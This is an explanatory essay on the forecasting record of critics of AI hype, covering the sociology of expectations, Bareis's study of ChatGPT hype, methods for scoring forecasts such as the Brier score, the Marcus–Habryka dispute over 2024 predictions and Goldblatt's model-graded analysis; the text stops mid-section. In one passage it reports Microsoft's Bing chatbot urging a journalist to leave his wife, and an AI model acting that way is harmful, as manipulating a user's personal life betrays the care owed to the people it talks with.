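# How well critics of AI hype have forecast AI, 2018 to 2026

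## Who the critics of AI hype are and what their critiques imply about the future

A claim about what a technology can or will do is hype if it goes beyond what the evidence supports. Scholars, engineers and journalists have long described claims about artificial intelligence (AI) as hype. Since 2018 they have mostly criticized claims about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and about the language models that came out of it. A hype critique is a text whose main argument is that prominent claims about AI are hype. Some hype critiques contain dated forecasts, but even the many that don't would look mistaken if AI went on to do what its promoters had promised.

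A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. During training, it predicts the tokens in an enormous body of real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that govern the calculation, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that did come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers then train the model further on good answers and on ratings of its output, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Scaling means improving models by training them with more data, parameters and computing power. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that the average prediction error follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power cuts the error by about the same small percentage. Much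 of the disagreement between critics and enthusiasts is about whether lower prediction error keeps leading to new abilities.

### Promises and their effects

Much of the scholarly criticism comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how society shapes science and technology, and vice versa. One branch of it, the sociology of expectations, examines how promises about the future attract money, allies and policy in the present. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* is about how people informally produce and circulate expectations, which happens constantly outside official foresight exercises.

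The idea owes most to the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip. Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. Galanos's doctoral thesis in STS, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sums up how this happens. Someone says a technology could reach a certain level of performance. The only reliable way to check the claim is to try, so the claim becomes a reason to pay for an attempt. Other firms and governments then feel they must catch up or miss out. Galanos's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Once people called it a law, chipmakers had a target to meet. STS scholars use the word performativity when a statement about the future can help bring about or prevent that future.

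Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, urged a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future", which became the young field's slogan. They studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. Using old documents, interviews and focus groups, they compared what people had once expected of biotechnology with how people later remembered those expectations, and examined how people used those memories when talking about the next technology. They acknowledged that promises fail, writing that the past "is littered with failed futures", but deliberately set prediction aside to study the strategies and metaphors people use when they invoke the future. The same journal later published an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, which became the field's standard reference.

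The central idea is to study the effects of promises rather than whether they are true. Galanos gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot that roboticists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh placed in a local supermarket as a shop assistant. It could not hold conversations over the background noise, and after a week the owners asked the team to take it back. A forecaster would record one failed deployment, but Galanos studied how the press covered it. In January 2018, within a day of the first, fairly sober report, the press was running headlines that the robot had been "fired" or "sacked" for alarming customers. Galanos connects that wording with a wider mood in which people had begun to talk about robots as having rights.

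Work of this kind can explain a lot about a promise without showing whether it will come true. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom and found that many of them resented hype but also exaggerated a little themselves to win funding. This finding is about research funding, and Galanos states that whether the promises were realisable was beyond the scope of the thesis.

### The hype cycle and AI winters

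Two popular ideas about technology contain forecasts. One is the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner popularised. Expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a peak, drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a "plateau of productivity", where use becomes routine. (A plateau in AI progress, by contrast, is a lasting slowdown in how much new systems improve on earlier ones.) Anyone who says a technology is at the peak is therefore predicting that expectations of it will fall.

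STS scholars tend to distrust the hype-cycle model. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, recalls Rip's criticism that it is a "folk theory" with no empirical basis, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the complaint that it is simplistic and misleads the people who rely on it. The founders of the sociology of expectations had earlier left the matter open. The programme of their Utrecht workshop, Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), lists a session on hype-disappointment cycles "as a general phenomenon?" Belsunces Gonçalves still accepts a looser version, in which disappointment often follows rising expectations. Whether AI has followed the curve is an empirical question.

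The other idea is the AI winter, a period of years when AI funding and interest fall sharply. The phrase plays on "nuclear winter". Galanos counts two, one from the 1970s and one from the early 1990s, and some authors add an earlier one in 1966, after a critical report on machine translation. The 1970s and 1990s winters both followed promises that researchers could not keep.

Galanos has two objections to the "AI winter" metaphor. First, AI is a bundle of techniques, many of which kept improving through the lean years, often under other names. Second, seasons return, so calling a downturn a winter implies that another will follow. Critics who predict a winter in every boom will be right about some of them. Writers warned of a new AI winter in 1984, 2008 and 2020. An actual winter followed the 1984 warning some years later, but the 2008 warning came shortly before the revival of the 2010s.

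### Hype studies and the case of ChatGPT

In the past few years some of these scholars have studied hype as a subject in its own right. The hype-studies group grew out of a panel that Vassilis Galanos and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist in Barcelona, convened at the 2024 joint conference of two STS associations, according to *Multi-Author paper out* (2026), a notice from Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg. The political scientist Jascha Bareis is another co-founder. The group held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. Over 400 people registered, including journalists, designers and psychologists, according to Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025).

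The group studies who can create hype, how it spreads and who gains from it. Its February 2026 position paper, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, by Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, argues that hype shapes which futures people consider possible and worth funding, often to the exclusion of alternatives. The group's aims are political as well as scholarly. It wants to spread "hype literacy" among the public. The introduction to Tech Policy Press' *The Hype Studies Series*, which two of the founders helped to produce, argues that inflated AI promises serve venture capital and undermine democratic accountability.

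Critics in this circle define hype differently, and the definition affects which booms count as hype. Galanos follows van Lente and others in treating hype as shared rhetoric about an emerging technology, which may harm or help a field and need not be proven false. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic that rests on the emotional staging of something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", which makes error part of the definition. The communication scholar Devon Powers, whose 2012 definition Bareis extends, went further and included a resulting "crisis of value", so a boom that never ends in a crisis would not count as hype. Bareis disagrees, arguing that someone always profits from hype, even when it subsides.

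Bareis's own study asks how ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, became the object of so much excitement. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 articles from *The New York Times*, covering the period up to August 2024, and coded their metaphors, motifs and storylines. Four building blocks emerged:

- "Strategic ignorance": companies presented a predictor of text as a source of knowledge, with OpenAI's landing page inviting users to "Ask me anything".
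- "The weird and eerie": reporters and users dwelt on uncanny behaviour, most famously when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
- "The battle": the press staged competition between companies as a race or a war. Bareis found this metaphor more in the newspaper's framing than in what the executives said.
- "Crossing the line of the normal": prominent figures spoke of salvation or apocalypse, as in the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. For Bareis such warnings are themselves hype, since they credit chatbots with vast powers and draw attention away from questions such as who owns the models and the data.

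The study is a persuasive account of how excitement spread, at least through one American newspaper. It is much weaker evidence that the claims were exaggerated, because Bareis does not compare them with what the systems went on to do. On that point, Bareis relies on a short description of language models, citing a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bareis reasons that models map statistical relations between tokens and are therefore not designed to represent the world, so they understand nothing and their errors should surprise nobody. This draws a conclusion about what a trained model can do from a premise about how developers train it. An opponent would reply that predicting text about the world really well may require some internal model of the world. Settling whether it does requires evidence about the models' behaviour and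 inner workings.

### Four groups of critics

Scholars who study hype are one group of critics, and they rarely make the boldest forecasts. The group consists of science and technology studies (STS) scholars and historians of technology, including Galanos, Bareis, Belsunces Gonçalves and the historian Lee Vinsel. In 2021 Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. These writers mostly study how promises affect funding, regulation and public debate, and they tend to make predictions about AI itself only in passing.

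Critics from linguistics and computing make claims about the AI systems themselves. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that language models produce plausible text without understanding and that companies sell them as something more. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), are more selective. They regard much software that claims to predict people's behaviour as worthless, but they accept that chatbots have real uses and expect AI to spread through the economy slowly.

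Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks are the best-known critics among cognitive scientists and roboticists. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that deep learning alone will not produce reliable reasoning. Brooks co-founded the robot maker iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, with dates, about robots, self-driving cars and AI, and he has publicly scored them every year since.

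The financial and technology commentators include Ed Zitron, who argues in his newsletter and podcast that AI companies spend far more than their products can earn. These commentators cite revenue, debt and the cost of computing as evidence, and they make predictions about companies and markets.

Anyone who scores the critics has to keep these groups separate. The most explicit forecasts come from Marcus, Brooks and Zitron, so a pooled score would mostly measure those three, and STS would get credit or blame for statements that no STS scholar made. Critics also repeat other people's forecasts. Bareis writes that AI faces, "as some argue", a bubble about to burst, citing a column in the *Los Angeles Times*. Galanos quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who in 2018 used the phrase "latest deep-learning bubble" himself but attributed the fear that another AI winter would follow to many AI scientists.

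Agreement between the groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bareis is an STS scholar whose view of what language models are comes largely from a group of computing scholars, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. If that view is wrong, a tally that treated Bareis and that group as independent would count the same mistake twice.

### How a charge of hype implies a forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning around 2050 and that "we expect this to happen already next year". According to Bareis, NGOs and scientists criticised her for hyping AI. Their criticism contained an implicit prediction about 2026, meaning a claim about the future that a text commits its author to without stating it as a forecast. Such a prediction needs no date or probability.

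How much the charge of hype implies about the future depends on what the critic means. A critic may mean only that the evidence available in 2025 did not justify such confidence, which could be true even if the event then happened. Or the critic may mean that it would not happen. If von der Leyen's words amounted to a probability of 90%, a critic who calls them hype must hold a lower one, but it could be 60% or 5%. If the event happens, only a critic who gave it 5% has made a serious error, and readers cannot tell from the word "hype" alone which probability the critic had in mind. Under Galanos's neutral definition, calling a promise hype implies no forecast at all, which is close to the common defence that critique is not forecasting.

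When critiques make predictions, the predictions fall into four kinds. One is a plateau, which critics imply when they call the expected gains from scaling hype. Galanos's thesis has a weak example in a table of three rounds of AI hype. The table lists reasons for "failure", including a saturation of applications, even for the round that began in 2010 and was still under way. But Galanos expressly rejects the belief that history runs in circles, so the entry is weak evidence of a firm forecast.

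Claims about the nature of language models imply that there are things these models will never be able to do. If a model lacks understanding because of how it works, a larger model of the same design will lack it too, and should also fail at tasks that require understanding. Bareis argues this way and expects models to have trouble with historical facts and logic.

Critics who doubt that AI works well in practice imply that deployments will fail, with organisations withdrawing the systems, gaining little from them or waiting far longer than vendors said. These critics often don't make an explicit prediction. In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025) contrasts the promised industrial revolution with the "AI slop" that users encountered, but writes only that "time will tell" whether AI can handle taxes and medical records in public services.

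Talk of a bubble implies that investment and expectations will collapse. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Belsunces Gonçalves said without hedging that AI cannot deliver the promised profit, and recalled that Bareis had always expected a bailout with public money "at some point". These are both economic forecasts by STS scholars and should count in the field's forecasting record, though neither has a date.

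None of the four kinds implies another. Techniques kept improving during earlier AI winters. A plateau could leave existing models profitable for years, and a model may gain an ability that few organisations ever use. Investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as many did with internet companies after 2000.

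## How to turn a critique into a forecast and score it

Scoring a critic means deciding which texts to read, which statements in them are predictions, and what would have shown each prediction to be wrong. Critics of AI hype seldom make these decisions themselves. The scorer makes them, usually years later and already knowing how things turned out, so each decision can bias the result. The main safeguard is to choose the texts and write the scoring rules before checking any outcome, and to record every judgement.

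People have scored commentators in roughly this way before. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011) checked 472 predictions by 26 people who wrote newspaper columns or appeared on American Sunday political shows. Most of them did no better than a coin toss, according to the announcement by Hamilton College, where the five authors were students (*Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*). Critics of AI are harder to score because so many of their predictions are implicit.

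### Choosing authors and texts

Famous quotations make a poor sample because people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong or came strikingly true. A list someone else compiled for another purpose is a better source of names. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of those with predictions old enough to check had done badly. For contrast, Luu added a few successful predictors from memory, and warned that this could bias the comparison. Luu later reviewed one of the AI critics in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

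In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, then searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and excluded their fiction.

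A ready-made list still favours people who attract attention. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection of AI forecasts, Taylor found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. But Taylor added that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. A list of prominent AI critics probably has the opposite bias, since journalists have little reason to quote a critic who expects moderate progress.

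Social media posts are usually blunter than journal articles, so comparing Marcus's posts with an article by Bareis would partly compare two genres. A fair sample of STS might be every article on AI in certain journals over certain years. Most of those articles would contain no forecast, and the scorer should report how many, so that a handful of predictions doesn't make forecasting look like the field's main activity.

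### Extracting the claims

The scorer copies out every statement about the future from each text, leaving out descriptions of the present, definitions and moral judgements. When a prediction is implicit, it helps to write a paraphrase beside the original sentence and have a second reader do the same independently. If one reader writes "this will not happen by 2026" and the other writes "nobody has shown that it will", the sentence is too ambiguous to score.

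A single sentence may also contain several predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), which had volunteers mark 172 of his predictions for 2009, counted this sentence as two. One volunteer marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional ones true. By those marks, the sentence gets half credit if it is split and none if it is scored as a whole. Splitting therefore helps writers who surround a bold claim with safe ones. Scoring whole sentences penalizes writers who go into detail, because one wrong detail makes the whole sentence false.

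Commenters on Armstrong's results raised the related problem that predictions can depend on each other. If someone made a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, nearly all of them would come true or fail together. Marcus's list of predictions for 2025 has separate entries for unreliability, hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and mistakes in reasoning. These are different faults, but a model that hallucinates is also unreliable, so three correct entries are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than three independent successes. A scorer can count each group of related claims once, or report the totals with and without grouping.

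### Supplying a date and a measurable outcome

Old forecasts are often impossible to grade. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and found many of them too imprecise to judge. Even for precise forecasts, the information needed to check them was sometimes missing. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

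Critiques of AI have the same faults over shorter periods. Belsunces Gonçalves, for example, states that AI cannot deliver the promised profit. A scorer might turn this into the forecast that no company whose main business is developing language models will report a net profit for any calendar year up to 2028. The subject and direction come from Belsunces Gonçalves, but the scorer added the type of company, the accounting measure and the year. The scorer also replaced "the promised profit", which is presumably enormous, with any profit at all, so one small profit would refute the forecast but not the original claim. The verdict needs to show these changes to readers, because the critic is not to blame if the forecast fails by a deadline the scorer chose.

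Of the details a scorer adds to a critique, the deadline most easily decides the result. A later deadline helps predictions that something will happen, such as the bubble bursting, and hurts predictions that something won't, such as language models ever reasoning reliably. Critics make both kinds. When a critic is attacking a dated promise, the fairest deadline is the date in the promise. Otherwise, the scorer can try two deadlines and report whether the verdict changes. Brooks's scorecard already contains dates, so the scorer has much less to add.

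### Assigning a probability

Few critics give percentages. They write "will", "is unlikely to" or "may", and the scorer has to turn the words into numbers. The journalism institute Poynter reported that the Hamilton students used a scale from 1, for "will not happen", to 5, for absolutely will happen. Marcus gives scorers more help than most critics. He sorted 25 predictions for 2025 into 17 of high confidence, six of medium and two of low, but the scorer still has to decide whether "high" means 80% or 99%. One of the medium predictions was that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. "Medium confidence" sounds like more than 50%, but "could well be" might easily mean less.

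Assigning a probability to each claim lets a scorer credit authors for knowing which of their claims are shaky, but the scores can end up measuring prose style instead. Opinion writers sound certain by habit, while academics hedge, so a scorer who reads every "may" as 50% gives academics a middling score whatever happens. Karnofsky chose not to have Arb estimate the three novelists' confidence, partly because he suspected that past norms had discouraged people from expressing uncertainty. A scorer who does assign probabilities should use the same table to convert words into probabilities for all authors, settle it before resolving any claims, and then repeat the calculation with a less extreme table, in which, say, "will" counts as 80% instead of 95%.

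### Resolving each claim

Once the deadline has passed, the scorer marks the claim right or wrong. Until then, the claim is open. A claim is unscorable if no outcome by any stated date would count as a failure. The scorer counts these too, because they show how often an author makes claims that can't be tested. Luu found most predictions by the futurists John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler too vague to score. Armstrong's volunteers could not decide on slightly more than 10% of Kurzweil's predictions.

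Leaving open claims out of a score can bias it against critics when events can settle a claim before its deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, leaves open claims out of its totals, which in August 2026 excluded seven of the 12 forecasts it was following. Suppose a critic says that no AI system will perform some task before 2030, and an enthusiast says that one will. If a system performs the task in 2026, the critic is immediately wrong and the enthusiast right. If none does, both claims stay open until 2030. A count of settled claims made in 2026 would therefore include all of the critic's failures so far on such claims and none of the successes. It is fairer to count only claims whose deadlines have passed and to list early failures separately.

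It also matters who scores the forecasts. At Open Philanthropy, the people who made predictions usually scored them too, which it listed as a source of bias in its records. It also warned that its scored forecasts were not a random sample of all it had made. Outsiders instead have difficulty settling on criteria. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, one user opened a market on Marcus's predictions for 2029. According to a copy of that market, Mantic's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the user thought Marcus's verdicts on 2024 were "somewhat debatable" and planned to go by "general consensus" instead. The user conceded that this was not well defined and promised not to bet. Another user offered stricter written criteria, and someone questioned in reply whether they would get any closer to the correct answer. Strict criteria are easier to apply but may miss what the author meant.

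### Weighting by surprise

Anyone can be right almost every time by predicting the obvious. One of Heinlein's correct forecasts was that there would be no time travel. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and attributed it to Caplan's habit of taking the other side of bad bets and mostly making very conservative predictions.

Arb dealt with this by rating each prediction for difficulty on a five-point scale:

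1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative, but in line with the trend
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

The ratings help explain why Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was better than Clarke's. Both got about half of their predictions right, but more of Asimov's successes looked hard to foresee.

The adjustment is especially important for AI critics, because many of their claims are that something will not happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, end in a yes. Someone who answered no to every question would be right about 70% of the time without knowing anything about the subjects. The figure depends on how people choose and word the questions, but a critic who is right 70% of the time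 may have shown no skill.

Difficulty ratings are prone to hindsight bias, because past events tend to look as if everybody expected them. The best remedy is to check what others were saying when the author wrote, in surveys, prediction markets or company announcements. Even then, a claim that surprises technology journalists may already be widely accepted among engineers.

### The Brier score

The usual way to combine probabilities with outcomes is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Researchers now also use it to grade the forecasts of language models, as in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), which gives the formula

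B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). Someone who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25.

A hypothetical critic makes ten predictions. Seven are near-certainties, which the critic puts at 99%, and all of them come true. The critic gives 95% to the other three, which are bold, and they all fail.

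| Predictions | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safe ones | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Three bold ones | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 | 2.7075 |
| All ten | | | | 2.7082 |

Dividing the total by ten gives 0.27. The critic was right 70% of the time but still scored worse than someone who assigned 50% to every claim. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the critic's overconfidence in the three bold claims. If the critic had assigned those 60%, the hit rate would have been the same and the score would have been 0.11.

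Squaring the error makes stating one's honest belief the best strategy. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by saying 100%.

Critics can still improve their Brier scores by answering easy questions. If the critic adds ten more safe predictions at 99% and they all come true, the score falls from 0.27 to about 0.14, although the critic has shown no new insight. One remedy is to compare the critic with someone else on the same questions. An observer who also gave the safe claims 99%, but gave the bold ones 40%, would score 0.05 on the original ten, so the critic's score is between five and six times as bad. The ten extra predictions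 would also halve the observer's score, so the ratio would hardly change.

Ten predictions is also a very small sample. If just one of the bold claims had come true, the critic would have scored 0.18 and done better than the coin. Many AI critics have made ten or fewer scorable predictions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

### How the grader changes the grade

Two graders can apply the same method to the same predictions and reach quite different results. Kurzweil's own count for such predictions was 102 correct out of 108, or by another tally 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong's nine volunteers judged 42% of the predictions they marked to be true or weakly true, while a separate group of volunteers judged 30% to be. Luu went through the Wikipedia list that a supporter of Kurzweil had cited for the 86% figure and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

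On 10 March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven predictions for the end of that year, using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, as the point of comparison. At the New Year, he reviewed them and judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released.

Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and gave each prediction a mark between 0 and 1. Unlike asking whether a prediction sounds right, this inversion test makes the grader notice vague claims, because a vague claim can fit almost any year and its opposite will often fit about as well.

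| Prediction for the end of 2024 | Marcus | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Right: there were many | 0.35: more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk for o3 | 0: models that reason were a massive advance |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | Right | 0.8: ambiguous, leaning true |
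| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right: far less than most people expected | 0: among the fastest adoptions in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right: modest at best, apart from chipmakers | 0.1: very large across the industry |
| Total | 7 out of 7 | 3.25 out of 7 |

Habryka thought that 4 out of 7 would also be defensible, but that 5 would be a stretch. If a scorer assigns every prediction a 90% probability, Marcus's verdicts give a Brier score of 0.01. Habryka's marks, if they are treated as outcomes, give 0.37.

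Habryka and Marcus agreed on most of the facts and disagreed largely about what the seven short phrases had meant. The second prediction is the clearest case. Habryka read "no massive advance" as the claim and GPT-5 as an illustration. On that reading the prediction failed, because in late 2024 OpenAI had produced o1 and o3, models that work through a problem at length before answering and did far better in mathematics and programming. Marcus replied that GPT-5 had been an explicit yardstick, that practically everyone had thought it imminent, and that it had not come. He had a point about the expectations, since in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 before the end of the year. The prediction was right and fairly surprising if it was about GPT-5, but it missed the most important development of the year if it was about progress in general. A claim put at 90% would score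 0.01 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter showed how Marcus could have avoided the dispute. He could have predicted that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, where the gain came from scaling up the initial training on text. The commenter thought this prediction would have been right but uncontroversial among people who followed the subject closely.

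Marcus has the better case on profits. Habryka counted the earnings of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, but "split 7–10 ways" only makes sense if it refers to the seven to ten companies that Marcus expected to build the models. Giving Marcus that point in full would raise Habryka's total to 4.15. Habryka is right about the wording of the forecast on the number of models, since Marcus stated an upper limit and the actual number exceeded it. Marcus objected that his number had seemed surprisingly high when he gave it. Another commenter replied that people in some circles had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023.

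Nobody could have settled the prediction of "modest lasting adoption" at the time. The phrase may mean adoption that is modest and that lasts, or it may mean that only a modest part of the adoption will last. Habryka meant the first, and accepted that the second would need another year or two of evidence. Marcus argued that many companies had run trials, and that a trial is not adoption. Habryka's inversion of the claim was also a problem, because whoever words the opposite can influence the result. As the opposite of "modest", he offered adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in American history, which leaves out everything between modest and record-breaking.

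Marcus called the critique uncharitable and asked for one that covered his predictions over a longer period. In his own review of 2024, which covered more than the seven, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment.

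### Sixteen out of seventeen

At the end of 2025 Marcus reported that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year were correct. He did not give a verdict on each one, so readers cannot tell which he counted as wrong. Taylor independently graded one of the 17 and agreed with Marcus that no single system had solved more than four of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

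If "high confidence" means 95%, getting 16 of 17 predictions right gives a Brier score of about 0.06, which is excellent, but how much credit that deserves depends on how hard the questions were. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue, that AI Safety Institutes would have little legal power, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Most of these would rate a 1 or a 2 on Arb's scale. Other predictions contradicted prominent people. Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would not arrive in 2025, whereas Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of that year. Marcus was clearly more accurate than Musk, but most forecasters would have made the same prediction as Marcus.

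The denominator is also uncertain. One of the 17 entries reaffirms three earlier predictions, so a scorer who split it would have 19. The figure leaves out the eight predictions that Marcus made with medium or low confidence. Reporting the high-confidence predictions separately is fine, but a Brier score needs all 25, because expressing less confidence is meant to reduce the penalty when a prediction fails.

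Marcus predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for the previous year. He reasoned that the field had become more open to new ideas, which made genuine progress more likely.

### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

Scoring everything a critic has published avoids cherry-picking but takes a lot of work. In early 2026 the programmer Dave Goldblatt used language models to score the 474 posts that Gary Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 (*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude extracted 2,218 claims and marked each against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. As a cross-check, OpenAI's ChatGPT separately grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own publications. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and was most accurate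 when he pointed to specific technical faults.

The results varied a good deal by topic. Goldblatt gave some of the figures in a Hacker News discussion, which is copied on the site frontpage. Of 120 claims about hallucinations, Claude marked 57% as supported. Of 63 claims about a bubble, it marked 41% as contradicted. Goldblatt added that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and that Marcus made these claims more and more often even as contrary evidence accumulated. The two analyses disagreed on borderline cases but agreed on claims about the bubble and about security flaws, another main topic. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy figure "a distraction", and the differences between topics are more informative.

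Even those differences are provisional, because no human checked the verdicts. When a critic asked why Claude had marked a particular claim as supported, Goldblatt acknowledged that Claude had stored neither its reasons nor its sources, and called the dataset closer to a first draft than a final verdict. Agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is only limited reassurance, because many of the claims are about the failings of language models, and two language models may well share blind spots.

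Many of the claims are not forecasts. One reader found that the supported ones included "a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", presumably a comment on a faulty AI picture. Others were opinions or truisms. Each record has a field for the claim's time horizon, but it was empty in the two records that another reader quoted, both about self-driving cars. If the bubble claims also lack dates, many that Claude called contradicted were still open in March 2026.

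Claude also scored each claim separately, which ignores how the claims fit together in an argument. Several people in the discussion said that Marcus tends to start from faults nobody disputes, such as hallucinations, and draw much larger conclusions about the collapse of the industry. When each claim is scored separately, true premises raise the score even if the conclusion is false, and there are nearly twice as many claims about hallucinations as about a bubble. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true premise would count for less when the author had used it to support a false conclusion. The score would be closer to what readers want to know, but the scorer would have to reconstruct the argument, which leaves more room for bias than scoring single sentences.

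Language models can do this kind of work better when the questions are precise and someone checks the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a test in which several models resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro disagreed among themselves on 131 of them. Two copies with identical instructions differed on 70 questions, and each differed on at least 100 from a third copy with other instructions, so the wording of the instructions affects the verdicts. An expert forecaster hired for the study then resolved a random 100 questions by hand and threw out three as defective, only one of which the automated system had caught. Marcus's prose is much looser than questions written for a forecasting test, so Goldblatt's dataset probably has a far higher share of claims that should be thrown out. Checking a random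 100 of its 2,218 claims by hand would show how often Claude's verdicts are wrong, to within about ten percentage points.

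## Predictions that progress would level off

A critic who predicts a plateau may be making either of two claims. The narrow claim is that adding more data and computing power to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, will stop producing large gains. The broad claim is that AI in general will stop improving much, whatever methods its developers try. The slogan "deep learning is hitting a wall" fits both. Gary Marcus, who made it famous, has mostly defended the narrow claim, while many of his opponents have attacked the broad one.

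The broad claim is wrong if new systems keep gaining abilities at least as fast as earlier systems did. The narrow claim is harder to test, because testing it requires data on pretraining alone, and OpenAI did not publish its record until November 2026.

### Marcus in 2018 and 2022

At the beginning of 2018, Marcus set out ten concerns about deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. They included its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new situations, and its lack of a natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. He cited an experiment on 16 programs that answered questions about short passages. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage reduced their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He also wrote that it was unlikely to disappear, but that it would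 have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI.

The paper hedges its forecast with "may well be" and gives no date and no test for what counts as a wall, though "approaching" suggests a few years rather than a few decades. Read broadly, the forecast was wrong for any deadline from 2020 on. The largest gains came in language, where Marcus had diagnosed some of the deepest problems. The claim that AGI will require other techniques remains unresolved.

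Marcus was more forceful in March 2022, when the magazine Nautilus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The title is a flat assertion, but the text is more careful: "we may already be running into scaling limits", and "perhaps already" nearing diminishing returns. Marcus had three main arguments:

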